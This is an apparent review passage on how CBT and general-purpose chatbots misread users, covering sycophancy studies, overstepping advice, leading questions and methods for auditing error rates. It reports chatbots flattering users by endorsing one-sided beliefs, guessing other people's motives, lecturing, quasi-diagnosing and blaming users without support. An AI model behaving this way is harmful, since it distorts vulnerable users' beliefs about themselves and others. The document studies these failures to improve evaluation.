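Real users ask chatbots to explain what other people meant. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used language models to search 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude, from one week in December 2025, for those that could leave users with distorted beliefs. Severe cases made up 0.076% of the total. Among about 7,200 moderate or severe cases, the possible distortion most often concerned what another person thought or felt. Claude usually contributed by endorsing what the user already believed, and less often by making claims such as "he is clearly a narcissist".

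Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) examined about 38,000 conversations in which people asked what to do in their own lives. An automated grader found sycophancy, or excessive agreement with the user, in 25% of the conversations about relationships and 9% overall. Claude sometimes agreed that the other person was in the wrong after hearing only one side, or helped users read romantic intent into ordinary friendliness. Across all topics, the rate was 18% when users pushed back and 9% when they did not. In tests on difficult conversations, Claude Opus 4.7 was about half as sycophantic about relationships as Opus 4.6, so developers can reduce the problem.

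None of this work, including the two tests with invented situations, measured whether an explanation of someone else's behaviour changed how a user treated that person. The nearest experimental evidence comes from *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), in which people discussed a conflict with an AI model. Those who received sycophantic replies became less willing to repair the conflict, perhaps partly because these replies mentioned the other person and their point of view less often. The experiment tested excessive agreement, so it can't establish how a reassuring guess about a friend's silence would affect a user.

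*Problematic Reliance on Generative AI in an Anxious Young Adult* (Armstrong, 2026) describes "Hailey", a patient with generalised anxiety disorder and depression. She asked ChatGPT questions such as "What does he mean by this?" and uploaded text conversations to find out whether a new partner was losing interest. She felt more confident at first, but later trusted her own judgement less. Hailey also used ChatGPT for emails, decisions and predictions, and had sought reassurance from people long before she started using it. Her case shows a pattern clinicians might look for, but it can't show that the chatbot's interpretations caused her loss of confidence.

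### What applies to a CBT chatbot

The percentages from these studies are not error rates for CBT chatbots, because Yuan and colleagues and Fong and colleagues tested general-purpose models without therapy instructions, and their simulated users asked directly for an explanation. A chatbot that follows a thought record would ask Leila what else might explain the silence. Neither study tested whether therapy instructions stop a model from offering its own explanation. The CaiTI and CRBot studies did not count guesses about third parties separately.

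CBT chatbots probably share the underlying weakness, because they run on the same kinds of model. Despite the structure, CaiTI's Guides invented links between a user's answers when they had to help someone who was stuck. A chatbot is in a similar position when a user can't think of another reason for a friend's silence.

The MentalLoom results suggest that the wording of the request matters. The models kept nearly every explanation tentative when asked for a list, but began to choose between them when asked for their own view. A chatbot that has to offer explanations would therefore do better to offer several. But even a tentative list can do harm if it comes too early. About one in ten of the models' first explanations implied rejection or hostility towards the user, so an anxious person who had already thought of one unkind explanation could receive a second. If Leila lists her own explanations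 first, the chatbot can wait until she runs out before adding any.

Leila can also leave the script and ask, "But why do *you* think she hasn't replied?" The chatbot could answer, "I can't tell from what you've told me. You've thought of two possible reasons, but only your friend knows why." That leaves Leila free to call her friend or wait another day.

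## Guiding the user without taking over

A chatbot can understand a user correctly and still do too much of the thinking for them. Suppose Leila has to present her report to the team tomorrow and writes, "I'm going to say I'm ill. If I present it, they'll all see I'm not up to it." She clearly expects her colleagues to think badly of her and plans to stay at home. The chatbot has to choose whether to ask about her prediction, sympathise with her or help her prepare.

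### Why the conclusion should be the user's

CBT therapists try to help patients reach their own conclusions by asking questions, which is called guided discovery. The Beck Institute's *Cognitive Therapy Rating Scale (CTRS)* (2021), a form for grading therapy sessions, assigns the lowest mark for guided discovery to therapists who rely mainly on debate, persuasion or "lecturing". Asking questions is not enough by itself, because therapists who seem to cross-examine the patient get the same mark.

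In *A Comparison of Responses from Human Therapists and Large Language Model–Based Chatbots* (Scholich, Barr and colleagues, 2025), one therapist gave a reason for this approach: "When we come to our own conclusions, we're more likely to believe them." Another said that clients who understand how they approached one problem can apply that understanding to later ones, which a step-by-step plan does not teach them to do. The user also knows things the chatbot doesn't. For example, Leila knows how her last presentation went, and the chatbot can find out only by asking her.

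Telling people that a thought is wrong may also make them defend it, whereas asking about the evidence may help them treat it as something to test. *Comparing researcher-curated AI-drafted feedback styles for negative automatic thought believability*, an experiment on written feedback, starts from this idea.

There is little direct evidence that guided discovery works better than telling users the conclusion. *The art and science behind socratic questioning and guided discovery* (2023), a review, found that the few existing studies link Socratic questioning to lower depression from one session to the next, particularly in patients with a pessimistic bias. It found no research on whether patients had improved more by the end of therapy. The preference for letting users reach their own conclusions therefore rests largely on clinical experience.

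Direct guidance is still right for some tasks. Leila will not discover a breathing exercise or the layout of a thought record by answering questions about her manager, so the chatbot should explain them. It can also help her plan practice, for example by suggesting that she rehearse the opening of her talk twice that evening. The therapists in Scholich and colleagues' study said they become directive when a client may be in danger, and tell the person to go to an emergency department. The chatbots in that study were directive about a family conflict but hesitant once the user mentioned suicide.

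A chatbot can therefore be fairly direct about how to do an exercise, but it should be more cautious about telling users what their experiences mean or how to run their lives.

### Five ways of overstepping

Each reply in the table answers Leila's message about the presentation.

| Way of overstepping | What the chatbot does | Possible reply to Leila |
|---|---|---|
| Early advice | Tells her what to do before it knows whether the advice fits | "Go in, and start with your strongest slide." |
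| Leading question | Words a question so that she can tell which answer it wants | "Nobody would judge you on one talk, right?" |
| Supplied counter-evidence | Argues against the thought before she has looked for evidence herself | "You wrote the report, so you know it better than anyone there." |
| Diagnosis | Names a disorder on thin evidence | "This sounds like social anxiety." |
| Pressing on | Continues with a step that she is resisting | "Let's list the evidence", after she has written "I don't want to do this now" |

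The professionals who reviewed CRBot's transcripts found examples of all of these except diagnosis. One objected to questions ending in "right?" because anxious people often agree with them "whether they believe it or not" to please the person asking. If Leila answered yes to "Nobody would judge you on one talk, right?", the chatbot would learn little about what she believes. It might still treat the matter as settled and ask her for a balanced thought.

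CRBot also supplied evidence against a user's thought instead of asking the user for it. The reviewer who raised this said that such help is sometimes necessary, but that it is more effective "if the client can get there first". A chatbot could follow that advice by asking an open question, then a narrower one, and offering a piece of evidence only if Leila is still stuck.

Praise can also give the chatbot too much authority. CRBot praised answers that had little content, and it used words such as "great" and "wonderful" for users' achievements. One reviewer worried that users would then work to earn the next "great" and feel they had failed if they didn't get it. Another preferred to call thoughts helpful or unhelpful. Wang and colleagues suggest replacing "That's great!" with "It sounds like you found something that works for you." Reviewers had similar doubts about asking for "a more positive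 thought", which implies that the user's first thought was wrong. They also had doubts about "classic example", which some people would hear as an insult.

Most of CRBot's advice encouraged users to keep practising what they had just learned, which the reviewers considered appropriate. They were more concerned about its advice on users' relationships. When one user had forgotten a friend's birthday, CRBot suggested explaining the lapse to the friend, and the user answered, "It is rude."

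Wang and colleagues take this to mean the advice did not fit. The user may have thought it rude to offer an excuse, or may have meant that forgetting the birthday was rude. In either case, CRBot suggested a solution before finding out what troubled the user about the situation. A reviewer described a much worse possibility, in which a chatbot advises a user to talk to someone who turns out to be physically abusive.

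### Advice in place of questions

Scholich and colleagues measured how much more advice chatbots gave than therapists. They wrote messages from two fictional people. One was caught between a girlfriend and disapproving parents, and the other described depression and social anxiety and later mentioned suicidal thoughts. Seventeen licensed therapists typed replies to the five or six messages from each person. In May 2024, the researchers sent the same messages to seven chatbots, including GPT-4, Claude 3 Sonnet and the companion apps Replika and Pi. Two researchers then classified what each reply did.

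| Average over both scenarios | Therapists | Chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| Asked for concrete detail | 6.6 | 3.4 |
| Made a suggestion | 3.0 | 7.4 |
| Taught or explained something | 2.4 | 3.7 |
| Affirmed something the client said or did | 0.8 | 2.3 |
| Reassured the client | 0.2 | 1.6 |
| Words written | 393 | 1,415 |

All these differences were statistically significant. The chatbots used more than three times as many words as the therapists, which gave them more room for suggestions, but they asked for detail about half as often. Both named the client's emotions 1.4 times on average.

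The therapists also read replies from ChatGPT, Pi and Replika without knowing which chatbot had written each one. One said that a good counsellor should not give clients "action items". The therapists' own replies contained three suggestions on average, although some of these probably directed the suicidal client to help. The chatbots therefore differed from the therapists in how many suggestions they made and when they made them.

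Therapists objected strongly to how some chatbots framed their opinions. Pi, for example, called it unfortunate that the user's girlfriend had "reacted with anger and threats", and told the user that they deserved someone who respected and supported them. A therapist found this unfair to the girlfriend, because the chatbot knew so little about her. The reply also implies what the user should do about the relationship.

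After two messages about symptoms, Replika told the second user, "It sounds like you're experiencing symptoms of social anxiety." Half the therapists liked this wording because it described symptoms and did not say that the user had a disorder. The other half thought a layperson would take it as a diagnosis. A chatbot could avoid the problem by asking when the symptoms occur and how much they interfere with the user's life.

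Several therapists disliked the chatbots' directive tone, and one compared it to an eager trainee's. Another liked Replika's suggestions but would have turned them into questions, such as whether the user had considered telling their family why their girlfriend was a good match. A question like that is easier to refuse than an instruction, but it still contains the advice. The therapist who made the trainee comparison also pointed out that in some traditional families nobody argues with the father, so advising the user to reason with him would only show that the adviser did not understand the situation. The chatbot needed to ask about the family before making the suggestion, since rewording it would not solve that problem.

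The fictional users sent the same next message whatever reply they received, so the study shows that therapists asked more questions, but not that those questions would have led to better advice. The chatbots were also general-purpose products with no instructions to deliver CBT, and newer models have since replaced the May 2024 models.

### CBT instructions and rigid methods

*How LLM Counselors Violate Ethical Standards in Mental Health Practice* (Iftikhar, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) examined models that did have CBT instructions. Over 18 months, seven peer counsellors with training in CBT techniques wrote and revised instructions for models from OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic. They tested the instructions in 110 sessions, playing the client themselves, and discussed the results in weekly meetings. Three licensed psychologists evaluated another 27 sessions, which the researchers simulated by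 having a model reply to clients' words from published transcripts.

The researchers grouped the problems into 15 risks, several of which concern how a chatbot guides the user. One of them is rigid methodological adherence. In several sessions, the model labelled completely different thoughts as black-and-white thinking. A psychologist complained that it reduced a client's experience to "generic and rote definitions" and gave irrelevant template advice. CBT instructions can evidently introduce a new fault, because a model that has learned a list of distortions may apply one whether or not it fits.

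The instructions did not stop the models from imposing solutions either. One psychologist said the chatbot would "lecture the client into change", and another said it offered solutions without asking for context. Its long replies made this worse by leaving clients little room to work anything out. A peer counsellor found that the model gave advice "when advice wasn't even needed". One of CaiTI's weaker components, a Llama model, also tried to solve users' problems when it should have acknowledged their feelings.

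Iftikhar and colleagues classify misleading claims about a user's behaviour as "gaslighting", a word that usually implies deliberate manipulation. One peer counsellor reported that a chatbot had told them their own actions were contributing to their mental health problems. Such a statement is sometimes justified. CBT teaches that avoiding a feared situation brings relief but can keep the fear going, so a chatbot might reasonably tell Leila that staying at home could make the next presentation harder. The chatbot errs when it blames the user's behaviour and nothing they have said supports the connection. A user who trusts the chatbot may then start to doubt their own accurate account of their life.

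The study does not report how often each problem occurred. The peer counsellors were still revising their instructions, so some problems may have come from early drafts. The study is therefore better evidence of the kinds of problem those models had despite CBT instructions than of how common those problems were.

The psychologists also criticised the models for agreeing too much. In one simulated session, a client felt that she was a burden and that her father wished she had never been born. The model acknowledged her pain and called this a heavy burden to bear. All three psychologists thought the reply had reinforced an unhealthy belief, and one described the client as out of touch with reality.

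The published messages do not show whether the client was wrong about her father. The model referred to "the feeling" that he "might" wish this, so it did not fully endorse her belief, but it offered only sympathy. Asking what her father had said or done would have helped, whether or not the belief was true.

### Too little guidance

A chatbot that never imposes a solution may accept whatever the user proposes. This is a particular problem in behavioural activation, a CBT technique for depression in which people plan activities likely to improve their mood. *Large Language Model–Based Behavioral Activation Chatbot for Young People With Depression* reports 48 simulated sessions in which GPT-4o played both the chatbot and the young people. Ten psychotherapists and advanced trainees graded the transcripts on 14 parts of the treatment, from 0 to 6, where 3 is satisfactory for a human therapist.

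The chatbot averaged 4.03 and passed on 13 of the 14 parts. Its score for planning activities, 4.98, was the second highest. But the experts noted that it often accepted activities, rewards and plans without checking whether they were suitable or feasible. For example, it accepted an evening nap without asking whether this was a good idea, though a nap could keep someone with insomnia awake at night. The high score is compatible with this criticism because a plan can specify what the user will do and when, and still be a poor choice.

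The chatbot also strayed from its plan when users challenged it. In one of its two lowest-rated sessions, the simulated user kept asking, "What if that doesn't help?" In the other, the user asked broad questions about motivation, stress and social skills. The chatbot answered each message but struggled to return to the plan. CRBot made the opposite mistake by continuing the exercise with a user who had lost interest. A therapist could have asked the sceptical user what made them expect the activity to fail, and used the answer to change the plan.

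Real users would probably have exposed this weakness more often. The experts rated the simulated users' difficulty at only 1.23 out of 6 and said these users complied too readily. One expert said real patients usually start by saying they don't know any activities. Only one expert graded each session for the main results, and when another therapist regraded 18 sessions, agreement was moderate.

These failures do not seem to come from a lack of textbook knowledge. Sinha and colleagues gave four small models 220 multiple-choice questions based on CBT licensing exams, and the models answered between 74.55% and 96% of them correctly. DeepSeek-R1-8B scored highest, but experts rated its replies the least effective, at 3.53 out of 5. The experts classified about two-thirds of its replies as validation and reflection and only 7% as Socratic questioning.

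The researchers left that model out of their main test, in which each model picked the best of its own three candidate replies. The other three models made 140 choices each.

| Model | Validation and reflection | Socratic question | Alternative perspective |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS | 115 | 25 | 0 |
| Mistral | 90 | 36 | 14 |
| Gemma 3 | 30 | 109 | 1 |

Sinha and colleagues conclude that all the models remained biased towards validation. The counts support this for GPT-OSS and Mistral, but Gemma 3 chose a Socratic question more than three times as often as validation. Its questions may have contained much validation too, since reviewers saw validation strongly present in 64% of their ratings of Gemma's replies and Socratic questioning in 53%. All three models rarely offered another perspective, which is a problem if a user has tried and failed to find one.

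A question labelled Socratic can still be leading. One simulated user claimed to make no errors at work and asked how they could be wrong about their coworkers. Gemma asked whether they could remember any feedback suggesting "room for improvement, even if it was minor". The researchers present this as better than Gemma's usual reply, which told the user that their view of the coworkers might be biased. The question lets the user answer, but it also shows which answer is expected. Asking about one of the disagreements with the coworkers would have been more open and closer to the problem.

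*The Art of Socratic Inquiry* (2026), which used mainly Chinese-language counselling data to develop a system that prompts such questions, also criticises models for passively acknowledging what users say and for asking few questions, often generic ones. Tests of newer models suggest a different problem. In *Move by Move*, Baldo, Pitorro and colleagues (2026) compared GPT 5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GLM 5.2 with human clinicians. They gave each model part of a real therapy transcript and had it write the therapist's next reply. They also ran sessions in which a model acted as the therapist from the start and a language model played the patient. A classifier sorted the replies into ten types, such as seeking information, challenging a belief and teaching a skill.

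When the models continued the human sessions, they sought information more often than the clinicians did. They often kept asking about a topic after the patient had given enough detail to move on. If a clinician had started teaching a skill, the models carried on with it, but they almost never started teaching one when they led the session. They rarely explained psychological ideas, although GPT 5.6 Terra did so much more often in the sessions it led. A chatbot that behaves this way might ask Leila one question after another about her presentation and never offer to help her rehearse it.

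Baldo and colleagues classified questions that tested a rigid belief as challenges, so the extra questions were for gathering information and not necessarily Socratic. They do not say that the clinicians' balance was better. The human sessions were spoken, and therapists could see and hear things that a text model has to ask about. The five psychologists who tested the categories agreed only moderately, and least on types such as challenging a belief.

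These results seem to contradict those of Scholich and colleagues, whose chatbots gave too much advice and asked too few questions. Newer models may behave differently, but the instructions also differed. Baldo and colleagues told their models to act as clinicians, using instructions developed with psychologists, while Scholich and colleagues used chatbots as released to the public. We can't tell from these two studies how much of the difference came from the models and how much from the instructions. The 2024 results suggest telling chatbots to give less advice and ask more questions, but doing this with a new model could make it worse.

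### Three replies to Leila

The right reply to Leila's message about the presentation depends on her earlier answers. The table gives three possible replies and the answers that would support each.

| Reply | Problem if nothing else is known | Earlier answers that would justify it |
|---|---|---|
| Overstepping: "You're catastrophising. You know this report better than anyone, right? Go in and start with your strongest slide." | It labels her thought, argues against it and gives advice before asking anything | She had decided to go and asked how to begin, which would justify only the last sentence |
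| Passive: "That sounds stressful. It's hard to face a meeting you expect to go badly." | It leaves her prediction and her plan to stay at home unexamined | She had said that she wanted to tell someone about it and didn't want to do an exercise tonight |
| Guided question: "What happened the last time you presented to this team?" | It assumes that she has presented to them before | She had mentioned an earlier presentation but not how it went |

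If Leila has never mentioned an earlier presentation, the chatbot could ask, "What do you picture happening when you start?" This helps her describe what she fears without the chatbot suggesting an answer.

Suppose Leila has presented before and answers the guided question with "ok I suppose". Padesky's *Socratic Dialogue Rating Scale & Coding Manual* (2020) advises therapists to be curious and ask follow-up questions until they have enough detail. The chatbot could ask what her colleagues said or did. Leila might remember that she lost her place once, that her manager helped her find it, and that two people asked questions afterwards. The chatbot should then ask what she makes of this, so that she can decide for herself whether her colleagues minded. She may decide that she could get stuck again but would probably be able to continue.

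At that point, direct help is useful. The chatbot can suggest that Leila write her headings on a card and practise the first two minutes aloud, then ask whether that is realistic this evening. This question matters as much as the suggestion, because she may have to look after a child or may not have finished her slides.

She could also give a less encouraging answer, such as "I froze and my manager had to finish it for me." That answer gives her prediction some support, so the chatbot should ask what happened just before she froze and help her prepare for that moment, rather than search for a kinder interpretation.

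## Counting the errors in a set of conversations

An auditor measures how often a chatbot misreads people by collecting conversations, having raters mark the errors, and dividing the number of errors by the number of chances the chatbot had to make one. The auditor's choices in this process can change the result severalfold. Nie and colleagues published enough of CaiTI's counts for others to rework them and see how this happens.

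### Choosing the unit

The auditor can count faulty replies, faulty sessions or affected users, and each gives a different figure.

| Unit | CaiTI's figure | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Empathic reply | 69 of 2,013 (3.4%) | How often a reply of this kind was faulty |
| Guidance in the CBT exercise | 8 of 103 (7.8%) | How often help was faulty when a user was stuck |
| CBT exercise | At most 8 of 454 (1.8%) | How many exercises contained faulty guidance |
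| Session | At most 69 of 454 (15.2%) | How many sessions contained a faulty empathic reply |
| User | Not reported, out of 20 | How many people received a faulty reply |

The 7.8% and the 1.8% are both calculated from the same eight replies. The 1.8% is lower because its denominator includes all the exercises in which the user needed no help, so it would mislead someone who wanted to know how well CaiTI helps people who are stuck.

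The reply is the best basic unit because a rater can compare it with what the user wrote. If the auditor also records each reply's session and user, the other figures can be calculated from the same data. Different kinds of reply need separate rates. Adding the follow-up guidance to the two kinds of reply in the table gives 82 faulty replies out of 2,223, or 3.7%. This combined rate is close to the rate for empathic replies, which made up nine-tenths of the total, so a reader couldn't tell from it that the rate for CBT guidance was much higher.

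### Defining an error

Raters need definitions that settle the borderline cases as well as the obvious ones. A first version could look like this:

| Error | Count it when the chatbot | Borderline case | Ruling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over-interpretation | States a feeling, thought, cause or connection that the user's words do not support | "Were you worried about the report?" | Record it separately as a tentative addition |
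| Misread hedge | Proceeds as if a doubtful user had agreed | Leila writes "I guess" and the chatbot asks how much she believes it | No error |
| Missed contradiction | Relies on one of two conflicting statements without mentioning the other | Leila changed her mind after weighing the evidence | No error |
| Mind-reading of a third person | Presents one explanation of someone's behaviour as known or likely | It offers several explanations as possibilities | No error |
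| Overstepping guidance | Advises, leads or concludes where it should have asked | Leila asked for advice | Error only if the advice depends on facts she has not given |
| Rejected valid answer | Asks the user to redo an answer that was good enough | The answer was valid but vague, and the chatbot asks for an example | No error if it accepts the answer first |

Raters should judge a reply only by what the user had written before it. If the chatbot tells Leila that she is terrified when nothing she has written suggests it, the statement is an unsupported guess, even if she answers "yes, I am". Raters should record her answer in a separate column to help show how often unsupported guesses turn out to be true.

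The auditor also needs a rule for counting multiple and repeated errors. The reply "You felt anxious because being ignored makes you feel worthless" contains three guesses, so it counts as one faulty reply with three errors. If the chatbot mentions the user's anxiety again in each of its next four replies, the auditor should record the first mention as a new error and the other four as repetitions.

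Without a rule on whether to count repeated errors, careful raters can reach different totals. Al-Otaibi, Alotaibi and Alsalmi (2025), in *Communication Errors in Human–Chatbot Interactions*, checked ChatGPT-3.5's Arabic answers to 43 questions from a mental health forum. One coder found 88 errors and the other about 100, partly because only one of them counted repeated instances of the same language mistake. Their final total was 102.

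The researchers used a general taxonomy of 17 chatbot errors, which covers faults in a single sentence, the response to a question, the conversation so far and social behaviour. Much of it derives from the philosopher Paul Grice's principle that speakers should be truthful, relevant, clear and as informative as necessary. Of the 102 errors, 34 were mistakes of grammar or spelling and 30 were repetitions. Nine contradicted the user, mostly by referring to a male doctor when the user had mentioned a woman. The answers date from September 2023, so the count is now mainly of historical interest.

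The contradiction category would be useful in an audit of a CBT chatbot, because a rater can check it against the user's words. But the taxonomy would probably miss most over-interpretation, such as telling Leila "You're terrified of losing your job" when she has said nothing to support it. That sentence is grammatical, clear and on topic, and it doesn't contradict anything she has said.

### Drawing the sample and hiding its source

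A random sample of replies gives an unbiased estimate of the overall error rate, but it has to be large. Estimating a rate of about 3.4% to within one percentage point takes roughly 1,270 replies, and more if many come from the same users. If raters find no errors in 100 replies, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%.

Random sampling may yield too few of the short or hedged answers that lead to errors. The auditor can include more of these, but then has to weight the results. Suppose a chatbot has written 10,000 replies, 500 of them to short answers. Raters read 250 replies to short answers and find 25 errors (10%), then read 250 of the others and find 5 (2%). Combining the two groups gives 30 errors in 500 replies, or 6%. But short answers preceded only 5% of all replies, so the overall rate is 0.05 × 10% + 0.95 × 2%, or 2.4%.

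Raters should not know which chatbot or version wrote a reply, or which one the auditor hopes will do better. The four therapists who judged CaiTI had helped to design it. Ideally, the sample also includes replies by human therapists. *Large Language Models as a New Tool for Therapists* (Lamm, Herbener and colleagues, 2026) used blinded clinician ratings to assess written replies for internet-based CBT.

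Hiding the source of replies from raters does not always work, because the length and style of a chatbot's replies can give it away. Shortening the replies would make them harder to recognise, but it might also remove a fault, since a long reply can leave the user little room to think. A better solution is to ask raters at the end who they think wrote each reply. If they guess no better than chance, as the psychiatrists in Jha and colleagues' study did, knowledge of the source probably didn't affect their ratings much.

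### Agreement and severity

At least two people should rate every reply independently. When errors are rare, the share of replies on which they agree is a poor measure of how well they agree about errors. Suppose two raters each mark 34 of 1,000 replies as faulty, but only 17 replies are marked by both, so each rater confirms just half of the errors the other found. They still agree on 966 replies, or 96.6%, mainly because most replies are obviously fine. Kappa, which allows for chance agreement, is only 0.48.

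The error count also depends on how the ratings are combined. CaiTI's four therapists decided by majority. If each therapist had a 60% chance of noticing a given error, at least three of the four would notice it only 48% of the time. Counting every reply that any therapist marked would catch 97% of the errors, but it would also count more sound replies as errors. If each therapist wrongly marked 2% of sound replies, almost 8% would be marked by at least one of the four. The auditor can report both totals, along with a third reached after the raters discuss the disputed replies.

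Severity needs its own scale, because a count gives the same weight to replacing "embarrassed" with "tough" as to giving advice that could put someone in danger. Three grades are probably enough. An error is minor if nothing later in the conversation depends on it, moderate if the user has to correct it or later steps depend on it, and serious if it could lead the user to do something harmful or adopt a harmful belief. Missed signs of a crisis need a separate count, because even one is unacceptable.

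Al-Otaibi and colleagues used a taxonomy that grades errors by how much they disrupt the conversation. This works for a booking service, where a confused customer gives up, but in therapy it can rank less harmful errors as more severe. A garbled word stops the conversation but does little harm. If the chatbot smoothly attributes a motive to Leila's manager, she may not notice and may spend the rest of the exercise on that motive.

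Nie and colleagues did not publish a severity scale for CaiTI's faulty replies, so another team could not apply the same standard to a different chatbot.

### From counts to rates

Every error rate needs an interval that shows how much it could vary by chance. The 95% interval is about 2.7% to 4.3% for 69 errors in 2,013 replies, and about 4% to 15% for 8 errors in 103. CaiTI's guidance may therefore have been anywhere from slightly to several times less reliable than its empathic replies.

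Many sessions can contain an error even when the error rate per reply is low. CaiTI wrote an average of 4.4 empathic replies per session. If each reply had an independent 3.4% chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error in a session would be 1 − (1 − 0.034)^4.4, or about 14%.

The errors were almost certainly not independent. Someone who usually writes one-word answers will get more faulty replies than someone who explains at length, and a misunderstanding early in a session can cause another later. If the affected sessions contained two faulty replies each on average, there were only about 35 of them, or one in 13. One in seven is therefore close to the maximum proportion of sessions affected in CaiTI's data. But clustering also means a few users could have had far more than their share of the errors.

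It also makes the intervals too narrow. Twenty people supplied the 2,013 replies, and the four long-term users probably supplied more than half. Statisticians allow for this by multiplying the variance by 1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*. Here *m* is the typical number of replies per user, weighted towards the heaviest users, and *ρ* measures how much more alike one user's replies are than those of different users. If the four supplied 60% of the replies, *m* is about 200. Even a *ρ* of 0.02, a low value chosen for illustration, multiplies the variance by five and widens the interval to about 2% to 6%. An auditor who has the data can avoid guessing *ρ* by publishing each user's error rate.

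Some of CaiTI's error rates cannot be calculated. 24 faulty replies followed answers of fewer than three words, but the total number of such answers is missing. The table shows how much the error rate depends on that total.

| Very short answers, out of 2,013 | Error rate after them | Error rate after all other answers |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 24.0% | 2.4% |
| 500 | 4.8% | 3.0% |
| 700 | 3.4% | 3.4% |
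| 1,000 | 2.4% | 4.4% |

If users gave 100 very short answers, these were ten times as risky as the others, but if they gave 700, short answers were no riskier. In the first case, a developer should probably have CaiTI ask for more detail before it responds. An auditor can count the short answers by labelling every user message in the sample as short, hedged, contradictory or clear before the raters look for errors.

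### Comparing chatbots with human counsellors

It is hard to say whether 3.4% is high, because therapists also misread people and Nie and colleagues had no human replies to compare. CaiTI's rate would be ordinary if therapists made unsupported additions in 3% of their replies to the same messages, but about seven times theirs if they did so in 0.5%.

*Therapy as an NLP Task* compares a chatbot with human counsellors, using ratings instead of error counts. The counsellors were volunteers on an online support platform, which gives people without clinical qualifications 25 to 40 hours of training in CBT techniques. The researchers took 27 of their text sessions, which users had agreed to make public, and gave the users' main messages to an OpenAI model with CBT instructions. Three clinical psychologists then rated both versions of each session without being told which was which.

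They used the Cognitive Therapy Rating Scale, which has 11 items scored from 0 to 6. These are the average scores on seven of them:

| Item | Human counsellors | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding | 4.4 | 3.4 |
| Collaboration | 4.12 | 2.9 |
| Guided discovery | 3.90 | 2.5 |
| Application of CBT techniques | 4.0 | 3.0 |
| Focus on key thoughts and behaviours | 4.0 | 3.70 |
| Pacing | 3.65 | 3.4 |
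| Setting an agenda | 2.4 | 3.2 |

The model kept to the structure better than the volunteers but was worse at understanding users and letting them reach their own conclusions. In one session, a user mentioned panic attacks and having a child. The human counsellor asked about the history of the attacks and learned that the user had recently become a father and felt new cultural pressures. The model did not explore whether the child and the panic attacks were connected.

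The human counsellors made similar errors. One psychologist complained that a counsellor had "assumed the client's issues were exactly the same as the counselor's", an over-interpretation that still seemed to work in this case. Another counsellor wrongly treated self-harm as a common response to stress. Both the volunteers and the model missed implicit signs of depression, such as a user writing "I'm worthless".

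The comparison probably favours the volunteers. The users were originally replying to a human, so they could not answer the model's questions or correct its mistakes. People may also have been more willing to publish sessions that went well. But the volunteers were not professional therapists, who might have scored higher. The psychologists agreed well on most items but poorly on the volunteers' interpersonal effectiveness, where the intraclass correlation was 0.26. This statistic measures how closely raters' scores match, and 0.60 or more usually counts as good. The psychologists disagreed over whether small talk and personal stories helped the session or distracted from it.

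In a fairer test, therapists and the chatbot would each write the next reply at chosen points in real conversations, and raters would judge all the replies mixed together. This would give a human error rate for the same messages, but it would still not show whether the user accepted or corrected each reply.

### Error counts and competence scores

Researchers more often rate the competence of a whole session than count its errors. In *Exploring the therapeutic competencies of large language models*, Herbener, Zachariae and colleagues (2026) had a chatbot give one CBT session to each of 65 young adults with mild to moderate distress. They compared its competence scores with those of human therapists in 18 earlier studies.

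*Study finds AI chatbots can conduct basic therapy sessions* (Dolan, 2026) describes the procedure in more detail. The participants were university students with problems such as perfectionism or anxiety about presentations. Each spent 30 minutes with the chatbot, exchanging 49 messages on average. A second model tracked the conversation and the time, and prompted the chatbot to move through four stages: building rapport, understanding the problem, trying a technique and closing the session. Trained graduate students then rated the transcripts on the Cognitive Therapy Scale, which is the same 66-point measure under another name.

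The chatbot reached 40 points, the usual threshold for competence, in 30 of the 65 sessions (46%, with a 95% interval from about 35% to 58%). Each participant had only one session, so no heavy user could dominate the result. The chatbot's adjusted average was 38.1, compared with 40.3 for human therapists.

The gap between the chatbot and human therapists depends on which human studies are included. Across all 17, the chatbot scored 0.296 standard deviations lower, a small but statistically significant difference. Against the six highest-quality studies, the gap was only 0.083 and could easily be due to chance. Against five medium-quality studies, the chatbot scored 0.516 higher. Most of the overall gap must therefore come from the remaining studies, in which human therapists apparently scored unusually high. The six highest-quality studies are too few to establish that the chatbot and the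 therapists were equally competent.

The chatbot did better than the human therapists on general skills such as empathy and collaboration. It was less reliable at identifying a person's key beliefs, guiding them to their own conclusions and adapting a technique to the individual. Herbener told Dolan that the variation between sessions surprised the team. The average of 38.1 does not show this variation, and users cannot know in advance which kind of session they will get.

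These results seem to conflict with the comparison with volunteers, in which the model scored poorly on collaboration. The two studies used different chatbots and raters, and Herbener's participants could respond to what the chatbot said. The graduate students also knew they were rating an AI and worked from text, although the scale's designers meant it for recordings in which raters can hear the patient's voice. Both studies still found that the chatbots were weak at guided discovery.

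Newer systems may score much higher. Intelligibberish's blog post *AI Outscores Human Therapists on CBT in Randomized Trial* (2026) summarises a trial of Limbic's software, which adds a "cognitive layer" to a language model. CBT-trained clinicians rated the transcripts without knowing their source. Sessions with the layer scored 43% higher than those with the same model alone, and about three-quarters scored above the level reached by the top tenth of human sessions. The human sessions came from only six therapists, who had to work by text.

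A high competence score does not imply a low error rate. In a session of 49 messages, the chatbot writes about 24. If each had a 3.4% chance of containing an error, as CaiTI's empathic replies did, more than half of the sessions would contain at least one. A rater might take a point off such a session for understanding and still pass it. A session with no misreadings could also fail, for example because the chatbot set no agenda and taught no technique. Developers need the competence score to check whether the chatbot delivers CBT, and the error count to find which replies to fix.

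Checklists are even less useful for measuring how often errors occur. In *Evaluating the Quality of Psychotherapy Conversational Agents*, Sobowale and Humphrey (2025) tested four popular therapy chatbots from OpenAI's store by playing two fictional patients with depression. The researchers answered yes-or-no questions about the chatbots, such as whether each one adapted its responses to the user. The chatbots scored between 0.83 and 1 for conversational ability. A chatbot that generally adapts its responses can get a yes even if it misreads several of the patient's answers.

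### Language models as raters

Clinicians' time is expensive, so developers increasingly use a second language model to rate conversations. The evidence that this works is stronger for broad qualities than for individual errors. *Modeling of Therapist-Client Dynamics in Psychotherapy Using LLM-Based Assessments* gave six models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, identical instructions for rating real therapy transcripts. Their overall agreement with human raters, measured by intraclass correlation, was good or excellent, ranging from 0.713 to 0.801.

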